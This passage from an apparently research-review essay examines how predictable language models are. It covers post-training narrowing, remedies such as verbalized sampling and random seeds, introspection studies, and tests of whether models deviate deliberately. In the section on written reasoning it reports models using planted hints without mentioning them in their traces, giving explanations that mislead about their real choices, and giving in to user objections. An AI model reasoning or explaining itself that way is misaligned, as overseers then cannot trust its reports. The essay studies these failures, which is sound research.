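| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors losses, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors losses, 70B | Hide-and-seek losses, 8B | Hide-and-seek losses, 70B |
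|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33% | 33% | 14% | 14% |
| Base | 48% | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | 51% | 48% | 59% | 47% |
| Tülu, plus preference training | 58% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Tülu, full post-training | 61% | 56% | 78% | 67% |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | 58% | 67% | 57% | 69% |

West and Potts rank the players by wins minus losses, which puts the base model first in every column. By losses alone, the larger fine-tuned Tülu model did slightly better than the base model at rock-paper-scissors. Losses are the better measure here because, once the opponent has guessed wrong, whether the model wins or ties doesn't depend on how predictable it was.

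According to West and Potts, the prompts covered only the game, the earlier rounds and the request for a move, so the results show how predictable these 2024 models are by default. A model told that its opponent could read its probabilities might play differently.

In the last test of the same study, people compared four-line poems on four topics by the larger base model and two post-trained versions. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but the most pleasant on none, and they preferred it overall on only one. Preference was almost uncorrelated with originality (−0.08) and modestly correlated with pleasantness (0.34). Readers' impressions of originality measure predictability less precisely than a predictor's success rate does, because a reader who sees a few poems cannot tell how often a model repeats itself.

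Asking for randomness can make answers more predictable. *You can't ask an LLM to be "more random"* (Browne, 2026) describes a company experiment on the blog of Springboards, which sells AI tools for creative work and promotes the variety of their output, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Kieran Browne asked GPT-4o for "a completely random word" 600 times, 100 at each of six temperatures. The most common answer was "quokka", with 155 replies. When the prompt asked for a random word "that I wouldn't be able to predict", "quokka" rose to 355. If "quokka" scores zero and every other word scores one, the average score falls from 0.74 to 0.41.

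GPT-4o seems to have given a typical example of an unpredictable word. This is a reasonable way to read the second prompt, but a poor strategy against a predictor that adapts.

A larger test on newer models found the same effect in one of them. In the early 2026 blog post *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for random first names about 37,500 times, varying the instructions. With the simplest prompt for a male name, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 trials. A longer prompt asked the models to imagine all names from every culture and period as "a flat, uniform distribution" and choose one at random. This prompt more than doubled the number of different names across the five models and added about one bit of entropy.

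Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, became more predictable with the longer prompt. With the simple prompt, its most common female names were Emma, Sophia and Sarah, none above 8%. With the longer prompt, "Amara" made up 48% of its female names, and the model's overall entropy fell from 3.9 to 3.1 bits. In the trials with no other additions to the prompt, it answered "Amara" every time. According to Smith, the models chose names that signal cultural breadth, so the instruction replaced one bias with another. Every prompt in the test required JSON, a format that narrowed answers in Parikh's later experiment, so the same models might vary more in ordinary chat.

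### How people compare

People asked for random numbers overuse 7 and avoid repeats, according to psychological research cited by West and Potts, who found the same two habits in post-trained models. In rock-paper-scissors, those models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to the way people grow more confident after a good result.

Simple machines can exploit such habits. At Bell Labs in the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine to predict which of two options a person would choose next. Shannon's machine recorded what the player did after particular patterns of wins and losses, and predicted that the player would do the same again. Both machines adapted to their human opponents and beat them more often than chance would explain. Against a player who chose by tossing a coin, they would have won only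 about half the rounds.

Repeated trials are a different task for a person than for a model. Someone who has to name a tree 100 times remembers the earlier answers and can deliberately give a different one. A model that gets each request in a new conversation has no access to its earlier answers, so its answers can vary only through random sampling.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) gave 28 open models the beginnings of published short stories, some from *The New Yorker*, and compared each model's continuation with the writer's. The average surprisal per token was typically two to four times as high for the writers' text as for the models'. The gap was wider for instruction-tuned and reasoning models than for their base versions. These results don't necessarily show that people are far less predictable than models.

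But Sui measured surprise with the model that wrote the continuation. A model's samples follow its own probabilities, so almost any text from another source will score as more surprising, even text by a writer with very regular habits. The finding shows that these writers depart from the predictions of fixed models, but it doesn't show how well a predictor trained on the writers' own work would do. The wider gap after post-training is more informative, because it fits the other evidence that post-training concentrates a model's probabilities.

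### Why post-training narrows answers

One explanation starts with the people who rate answers for preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, and that training passes this preference on to the model. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters give the more typical of two equally good answers a higher reward.

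Preference training usually maximises this reward while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each base probability to the power γ and rescales. Suppose three equally good endings have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The order stays the same, but the most probable ending becomes more dominant, as it would at a lower temperature. The same arithmetic would apply to a prompt that asks for something unusual, so a slight lean towards "durian" in the base model could become a strong one, making the replacement answer predictable too.

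To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used a public set of rated answers. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same rating for correctness, and tested whether the more typical answer got a higher rating for helpfulness. It did, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If clearly written answers are both more typical and more helpful, as they may be, part of α reflects good judgement by the raters.

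The bias also cannot explain all of the narrowing, because much of it happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems differed in meaning at each stage of training for a large Tülu model. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for the larger drop, as it did in Parikh's census.

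Fine-tuning can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either less or more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases. Two DeepSeek releases in the census suggest that the details of training matter too. Both descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7.

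Parikh traced one favourite, "serendipity", to possible sources in the training data. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo. In some of them, a model uses an invented tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word the tool returns most often, 21 times. Parikh acknowledges that this is only a correlation, but it suggests how a model could learn from examples to give one particular word when asked for a random one.

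In longer answers, narrowing can also undo a change made partway through. When Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, pushed a small Llama 2 chat model away from its usual description of the computer scientist Grace Hopper, the model drifted back to it, while the base model was more flexible. Forcing an unusual first word may therefore still produce a familiar sentence.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

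Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. The user prompts the model for several answers at once, typically five, each with a probability. The user can tell the model either to draw from its full range of answers or to give only answers with a probability below 0.10.

They argue that each kind of request has its own most typical response. The typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is a single stereotyped joke, while for a request for five jokes with probabilities it is a set of different jokes, which the model can produce even if training has made it very consistent. When they asked for US states directly, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote down probabilities for the states, these closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

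Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time did. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. With verbalized sampling, the diversity of the Tülu model's poems stayed near 30% throughout post-training. After preference training, the model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity this way, compared with less than a quarter when asked directly.

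How much of the gain comes from the probabilities is less clear, since a plain request for a list also helps. Human judges rated how different pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the range in up to 100 answers when given a plain request, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. With the requests in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, the figures were 76% and 78%, so the instruction's position affected GPT-4o's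 coverage more than whether it mentioned probabilities.

In the proverb experiment, the model has to give one ending, so something must choose from the list. If the model always lists the same five acceptable endings and a program picks one at random, a single guess is right only a fifth of the time, for a score of 0.8, but the unpredictability comes from the program. If the model picks from its own list instead, it may pick the same ending every time. The version with a limit of 0.10 comes closer to the scoring rule because it should exclude "fonder", provided that the model identifies "fonder" as its own most probable answer.

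### Adding random seeds

Smith tested another remedy, placing a different random string before each request for a name. The five Claude models produced 288 different names without a string, 672 with 16 random characters, and nearly 800 with the best kinds of string. Four common English words, such as "year fire jacket suppose", worked better than any string of random characters, and 64 characters worked less well than 16. Smith suggests that models can associate ordinary words with different names but learn to ignore long stretches of noise.

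The random strings did not always change the answer. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 111 trials of one setting with 32 random characters, and Sonnet 4.5 kept answering "Amara" in two settings with random characters. If one answer has nearly all the probability, a small change to the prompt may not be enough to produce a different one. Proverbs could be especially resistant for this reason.

A model may use seeds better if it has trained with them. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, attached a meaningless random string to each training example and gave the model new strings during testing, a method they call seed-conditioning. In one of their artificial puzzles, the model learned a hidden network from examples and had to produce new groups of three, each with two items and their shared parent. This resembles writing the pun "What kind of shoes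 do spies wear? Sneakers", where the writer must think of the last word before choosing the first ones. The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data.

With seeds, the models produced varied, valid outputs even under greedy decoding. Without seeds, the larger model, with 2 billion parameters, produced almost no such outputs under ordinary sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a seed fixes one plan at the start, so the model does not have to process many plans at every word, but they say they do not understand why arbitrary strings help. The method requires special training, and they have not shown that it works on realistic text.

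For any given seed, a greedy one-token answer is still the model's most probable token, but a different seed can make a different token most probable. A predictor with the seed and a copy of the model can compute the greedy answer exactly, but without the seed it has to guess. As with the program that picks from a list, the randomness comes from outside the model.

### Forbidding earlier answers

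Denial prompting bans part of each answer and asks again. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, applied it to 199 easy programming problems. GPT-4 solved a problem, a second request identified the techniques in its solution, and the next prompt banned one of them, such as loops. They repeated this up to five times and then tested several models on the resulting problems. GPT-4's results were:

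| Techniques banned | Obeyed the bans | Correct and obeyed the bans | Techniques absent from human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 0.0% | 15.3% |

Novelty more than tripled, but by the fourth ban GPT-4 produced no correct solutions that obeyed the rules. The novelty score also counts techniques in failed programs, so part of the increase may come from strange code that did not work. The results date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much better at programming. Banning a basic technique also makes a problem harder, whereas banning "fonder" leaves many easy endings.

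For the proverb, denial prompting would ban "fonder", then "colder", then "forgetful". This would show how many acceptable endings a model can find, but it would not make any single answer hard to predict. If the model always moves to the same next ending, a predictor that has seen the sequence once can predict each answer. The experimenter also has to work out which answers are predictable, which under the scoring rule is part of the model's task.

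### Variety within a model and differences between models

Very predictable models can together produce varied answers. If ten models each have a different favourite ending and always give it, their pooled answers are spread evenly over ten endings, yet anyone who knows each model's favourite can guess every answer. Ten models that each chose evenly among the same ten endings would produce the same spread, but a single guess would be right only a tenth of the time.

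In Smith's results, the names pooled across all models and prompts had an entropy of 7.1 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 137 names. For Sonnet 4.5 alone, the figure was 4.5 bits, or about 22 names. Part of the pooled variety came from the models having different favourites, so the combined answers looked more varied than any one model's were.

In the census, a high average surprisal can come from a steady preference for a few less common answers, as with Fable 5, or mostly from random variation, as with WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, WizardLM-2's average surprisal fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits, the lowest of all 105 models. Fable 5 would be easier for an adaptive predictor to predict wherever it always gives the same answer, even though its answers are unusual among the models.

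*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* separates these sources statistically. It asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each, and scored the originality and number of ideas in each response. The variation in those scores divided as follows:

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
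| Which model answered | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Which prompt it received | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Prompt wording had nearly as much influence on originality as the choice of model, so instructions can move a model towards less common ideas. Repeated runs accounted for only a tenth of the variation in scores, but this doesn't show that each model kept giving the same ideas, because two runs with completely different ideas can get the same originality score. Each score was also the mean over all the ideas in a response, about 48 on average, which evens out much of the randomness.

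Models differ widely in how often they repeat the wording of their ideas. Gemma 3 27B repeated particular phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique as strings of text. GPT-5.1 could still be predictable, because two differently worded ideas can describe the same use. One-word endings to proverbs mostly avoid this problem, so an experimenter can estimate predictability by counting how often each answer appears under the rule, separately for each model.

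## Telling deliberate deviation from noise and from habit

A model that answers "colder" after reading the scoring rule may have applied the rule, drawn an unlikely word by chance, or given the kind of odd answer it gives whatever the prompt. A single answer fits all three explanations, so an experimenter has to vary the prompt in several ways and see which changes alter the answers.

A testable definition of "deliberate" has six conditions. It leaves aside what intention amounts to in philosophy.

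| Condition | How to check it | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The deviation depends on the rule | Remove the rule and keep everything else | Sampling noise, or a trained "creative" style that is always present |
| It reverses when the rule reverses | Give zero to unexpected answers instead | Reaction to a single word, such as "unexpected" |
| It spares items the rule does not cover | Apply the rule to only one of two items | A creative style that the rule switches on for the whole reply |
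| The answers stay acceptable | Judge whether each answer fits the task | Failure to understand the prompt |
| It survives low temperature | Repeat the test at a lower temperature | Sampling noise |
| The model can identify its default answer | Ask about the default in a separate conversation | A habit that happens to differ from the expected answer |

To test whether a model deviates only where the rule applies, the experimenter can put two proverbs in one prompt and apply the rule only to the first. A model that follows the rule might end the first with "colder" and still answer "gain" after "No pain, no ...". If both endings are strange, the rule has probably made the whole reply playful. The experimenter should also run the test with the rule applied only to the second proverb, in case models simply become more conventional as a reply goes on.

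The acceptability test catches a confused model, which might comment on the scoring or name an unrelated object instead of answering "fonder".

Lowering the temperature makes deviations rarer when they come from noise and more common when they are a real response to the rule. Suppose that without the rule "fonder" has a probability of 0.98 and one other answer has 0.02. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which cuts the other answer to 0.0004. If the rule gives "colder" a probability of 0.91 and leaves "fonder" at 0.09, the same change raises "colder" to 0.99.

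The low-temperature check can fail a model that follows the rule well. If the model spreads its 91% over thirty endings, "fonder" is still the most probable single answer, and a low temperature will favour it. Spreading answers out is also the best strategy against an adaptive predictor, so the check suits only a rule with a fixed predictor. For models that do not accept a temperature setting, the condition without a rule has to exclude noise on its own.

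### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter collects 200 answers to the absence proverb in each of four conditions, and every answer is acceptable. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Line added to the prompt | Deviations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 4 | 2% |
| Predictable scores zero | "Predictable answers score 0; good unexpected ones score 1." | 182 | 91% |
| Unpredictable scores zero | "Unexpected answers score 0; good predictable ones score 1." | 2 | 1% |
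| Irrelevant rule | "In a quiz next door, predictable answers score 0 and good unexpected ones score 1." | 12 | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the scoring rule and the irrelevant rule, because their wording is nearly the same and only one of them applies to the answer. The difference is 91 − 6 = 85 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.026

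Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5 points, or from 80 to 90.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used a control much like the irrelevant rule. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The activations matched the word's usual pattern more closely when the instruction was to think about the word than when it was not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. But the gap shrank or disappeared when the reward depended on whether the user thought about aquariums, even though this changed little more than a pronoun in the prompt.

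*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) included a simpler control, which compared the false claim "The capital of France is New York" with the true, neutral sentence "New York is a city". The false claim shifted the models' internal states much further towards New York.

The interval of 5 points assumes 200 independent answers to one proverb, and it does not apply to other proverbs. If the experimenter instead collects ten answers to each of 20 proverbs, answers to the same proverb will tend to agree. In the extreme case, where all ten are always alike, each condition has only 20 independent observations, and the interval grows to about plus or minus 16 points. Rana, who took 16 samples per prompt in the forbidden-word experiment, therefore calculated intervals by resampling whole prompts.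 The first version of that paper resampled individual answers, which Rana lists among its errors.

The other differences in the example are much less certain. The irrelevant rule produced 4 points more deviation than no rule, with an interval of about plus or minus 4, so it may have had a small effect or none. The reversed rule lowered the rate by 1 point, which is well within chance, but the rate was only 2% to begin with and could hardly have fallen further. When a prompt has a very dominant answer, a model that ignores the reversed rule looks the same as one that obeys it. Adding some prompts whose top answer has a share of about 60% solves this problem, because a model that uses the direction of the rule should then deviate much less than its usual 40% when unexpected answers score zero.

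The rival explanations predict different tables, again with invented numbers:

| Explanation | No rule | Predictable scores zero | Unpredictable scores zero | Irrelevant rule | Acceptable answers when a rule is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model applies the rule | 2% | 91% | 1% | 6% | 100% |
| Sampling noise | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| A creative style that is always present | 90% | 91% | 90% | 89% | 100% |
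| Reaction to the word "unexpected" | 2% | 91% | 89% | 88% | 100% |
| Failure to understand the prompt | 2% | 60% | 58% | 55% | 40% |

With only the first two conditions, an experimenter could not tell a model that applies the rule from one that reacts to the word "unexpected". The last column is also necessary because the deviation rate counts only acceptable answers, so it doesn't show how many answers were nonsense.

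Real results may combine several explanations. If the rate had been 60% under the irrelevant rule and still 91% under the scoring rule, the scoring rule would have added only 31 percentage points to the effect of the wording alone.

A model trained on this exact rule could also produce the top row out of habit. Testing it on an unfamiliar variant helps distinguish habit from deliberate deviation. For instance, if only the second most predictable answer scores zero, "fonder" becomes safe, but a model that has merely learned to give odd endings will still avoid it.

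### Whether a model can identify its own default answer

A model can name "fonder" as the usual ending of "Absence makes the heart grow" without any information about itself, because the proverb is common knowledge. Asking for a member of a category is a harder test. For a cheese, for example, Claude Fable 5 would have to predict that it names "gouda" rather than the more popular "cheddar".

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own answers. The researchers asked a model about a property of its answer, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even, and compared each prediction with the model's answer in a separate conversation. Asking "What would you answer?" would be a poor test, because the model can simply answer the original prompt.

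Self-prediction tests are slightly older. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024, included questions about how a model would respond to a hypothetical prompt. According to Lindsey, several models of the time, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did moderately well.

Binder and colleagues found that without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question would. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. After training on examples of its own behaviour, it reached 49.4% on new sets of prompts. They also trained GPT-4o to predict a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using as many examples as the Llama model had received about itself. The Llama model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. The method failed on longer outputs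 such as stories, and even after training, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its reply no better than always guessing the most common answer would.

A model could be better at predicting itself than at predicting another model without any introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that the two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, which could also produce this advantage.

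*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without training them to predict themselves. In one task from its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model must predict, without reasoning first, which word it will write at a given position from first to tenth. Scores ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is weaker evidence that a model has information about itself that others lack, because the other models, unlike GPT-4o in the earlier study, had not been trained on the target's behaviour.

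Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how a model could predict its answers without examining itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. This also made it better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its training contained no such questions. The learned link between prompt and reply apparently carried over to questions about the reply. A model that predicts it will answer "gouda" might be using the same kind of link.

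*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the least favourable results. It asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and compared their predictions with measured rates. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But a model's measured rates correlated more strongly with its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

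These findings are compatible with those from Introspect-Bench, because predicting the next few words is a different task from estimating how often one gives in to pressure. The proverb is closer to the first. The comparison with AI agents in general is still worth copying. If a model predicts its default cheese just as accurately when asked about "an AI assistant" as when asked about itself, it has shown knowledge of assistants rather than of its own habits.

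The experimenter should ask for the default in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the rule, because a model may misjudge what it would have answered without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Including these details moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 units on a log-odds scale. When told to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them, the model gave answers 9.24 units from what it actually decided without them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the distance grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

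Christian and Mazor point out that a model, unlike a person, can get the true answer by sending the shortened prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The condition without a rule does this in the proverb experiment. It shows the default answer, while the model's own prediction shows only whether the model can identify that default. If Fable 5 wrongly predicts "cheddar" and then answers "gouda" under the rule, the experimenter should record an error about the default rather than a failure to deviate.

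### Evidence from inside models

Changing the prompt shows what an answer depends on but not how the model produces it. With open models, researchers can also read the activations and change them without changing the prompt.

Rana studied a small language model that processes text in 28 successive layers. When the prompt forbade the expected word, runs where the model avoided the word and runs where it used it looked alike until about layer 22, then diverged. Rana then copied activations from a run without the prohibition into the same late layers of a run with it. In prompts where the model had avoided the word, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, so those layers had been carrying the effect of the prohibition. In prompts where the model had used the word anyway, the same change lowered its probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition itself had made the word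 more likely.

Naming a forbidden word seems to make it harder to avoid. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. A rule against "predictable answers" has the advantage of not naming the word to avoid, such as "fonder".

Rana found that the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. Researchers who claim to have found an internal sign of deliberate deviation should likewise check how often it appears when the model fails.

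Ren and Wang interpret their tests of repeated words using psychology's distinction between automatic processing, which is fast and triggered by the stimulus, and controlled processing, which depends on context. In base models, an earlier appearance of a word helped just as much after many intervening items as after one. In most instruction-tuned models, this benefit shrank as more items intervened, and in some cases it turned into interference.

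In one task, models repeatedly classified words as living or nonliving. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier classifications with dots, base models kept about 15% of the benefit of repetition, whereas most instruction-tuned models did worse than on a word's first appearance. Ren and Wang also disabled the ten attention heads (components that bring information forward from earlier text) most closely linked to the effect. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 on a log-probability scale. In the instruction-tuned version, it fell only from 2.05 to 1.97.

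This supports the idea that post-training makes a model's response to familiar material depend more on context, which a model needs to apply a scoring rule. It is not evidence of deliberate control as the six conditions define it. Ren and Wang acknowledge that the instruction-tuned models may simply have learned to avoid repetition, which would be a habit. They also tested only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

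Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested more directly whether an instruction changes what a model does with the same internal state. They gave models a question, a false answer and an instruction to trust either their own knowledge or the user's claim if the two conflicted. They then looked in the activations for decodable representations of possible answers, such as Paris or New York, which they call "beliefs".

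The researchers selected cases in which the model had answered correctly, then slightly strengthened its representations of both the correct answer and the false one without changing the text. This flipped the final answer to the false one in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured trusting the user, but in only 1.4% when it favoured the model's own knowledge. They argue that the injected change cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both groups. They interpret the result as evidence that the model detects that the two answers conflict and then relies more on the instruction.

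A simpler explanation is that a model told to trust the user may already be close to answering "New York", even when it answers "Paris", so the same push would flip its answer more often. The instruction clearly matters under either explanation, but the simpler one does not require the model to monitor any conflict. Comparing only cases that started equally close to flipping would help to decide between them.

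The same study reports that models predicted the strength of their own "beliefs" on a three-level scale with 42% to 54% accuracy, compared with 33% for chance. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reached 48% to 57% with simple classifiers given only two names from each question, such as France and Rome, and none of the model's later processing. The models could therefore have relied on the wording of the questions. The result on flipped answers still holds against this objection because it did not depend on what the models reported.

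### Whether models recognise an answer as intended

An experimenter could also ask a model afterwards whether it meant to say "colder". Lindsey tested whether such answers depend on anything that happened inside the model beforehand. Lindsey asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say it, and the models typically called it an accident.

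Lindsey then repeated the test after adding the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted "bread" as its intended reply, and sometimes invented a reason for thinking of it. As a control, Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" pattern only after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the model's judgement depended partly on its state before the reply. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, and weaker or absent in other models. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

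In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed by noticing something unusual, without recognising that anyone had changed its activations. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often mistook these for injections. They could not test the Claude models because outsiders have no access to their activations. Their criticism concerns the detection experiment, but a similar doubt applies to the forced word, since a model may call "bread" an accident because the word doesn't fit.

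*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides some evidence that models form a plan which a forced reply could violate. Given an open-ended prompt, post-trained models had largely settled on a topic before writing their first token, while base models had not. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with a different topic, the models became less certain about what came next. Models could also report when someone else had written the start of a reply, but those reports relied on a different mechanism that operated only just before the model gave its verdict.

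Asking "Did you mean to say that?" is therefore a weak test for the proverb. A yes may partly reflect the model's earlier state, but it may equally reflect that "colder" is a sensible ending. A better test also forces some replies to be "colder" when the model would have said "fonder". If the model answers yes as often for these as for the replies it chose itself, its answers are not evidence of intent.

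### What written reasoning adds

A model that reasons before it answers might write that "fonder" is the obvious ending, that it would score zero, and that "colder" would be better. This trace shows that the model can identify the default and has read the rule correctly, and the experimenter can edit it. But the trace alone does not establish that the written steps produced the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can influence an answer. In one, the information passes through the written reasoning. In the other, the prompt determines the answer directly, and the written reasoning is plausible but plays no part in producing it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), reasoning counts as a faithful description only if its steps make a difference, the conclusion depends on them, and they include every critical cause.

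Models often fail the last requirement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers plant a hint about the answer in a prompt, models use it but mention it in only a minority of their traces. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the share below 20% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. People have a similar weakness. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes.

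*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a reasoning trace is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. With the proverb, a capable model can probably think of "colder" without writing anything down, so a neat explanation of why it avoided "fonder" may be accurate but isn't guaranteed to be.

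Editing the trace is a better test than reading it. The experimenter can replace "colder" with "forgetful" throughout the reasoning and let the model continue to its answer. If it still answers "colder", the written choice did not determine the word. The experimenter can also edit the reasoning to say that "fonder" scores one instead of zero, while leaving the rule in the prompt intact. If the model then answers "fonder", it is relying on its written account of the rule. If it still avoids "fonder", it is taking the rule directly from the prompt. The rule controls the answer either way, so avoiding "fonder" could be deliberate by the six conditions.

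Asking the model to explain itself more carefully does little to help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that affected the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Explanations can still be useful for prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

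gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answer. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Blandfort and Pawar found, perhaps because explaining one decision is easier than estimating a general tendency.

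Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if every predictor that read it answered wrongly. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

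The same method would work for the proverb. An experimenter could show an outside model the first model's answer, "colder", with or without its explanation, and ask it to predict the first model's answer when the scoring rule reverses or applies to a different proverb. If the explanation mentions the scoring rule and improves the prediction, it accurately describes something the answer depends on. If the first model gives the same explanation but still answers "colder" when unexpected endings score zero, the explanation is wrong.

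## What success or failure would show about agency

If a model avoids "fonder" under the scoring rule, it is tempting to conclude that the model is an agent, meaning a system that acts in pursuit of goals. The argument has five steps:

1. Without the rule, the model nearly always answers "fonder".
2. With the rule, it gives a different ending that fits.
3. The rule caused the change.
4. The model changed its answer in order to score points.
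5. A system that changes its behaviour in order to reach a goal is an agent.

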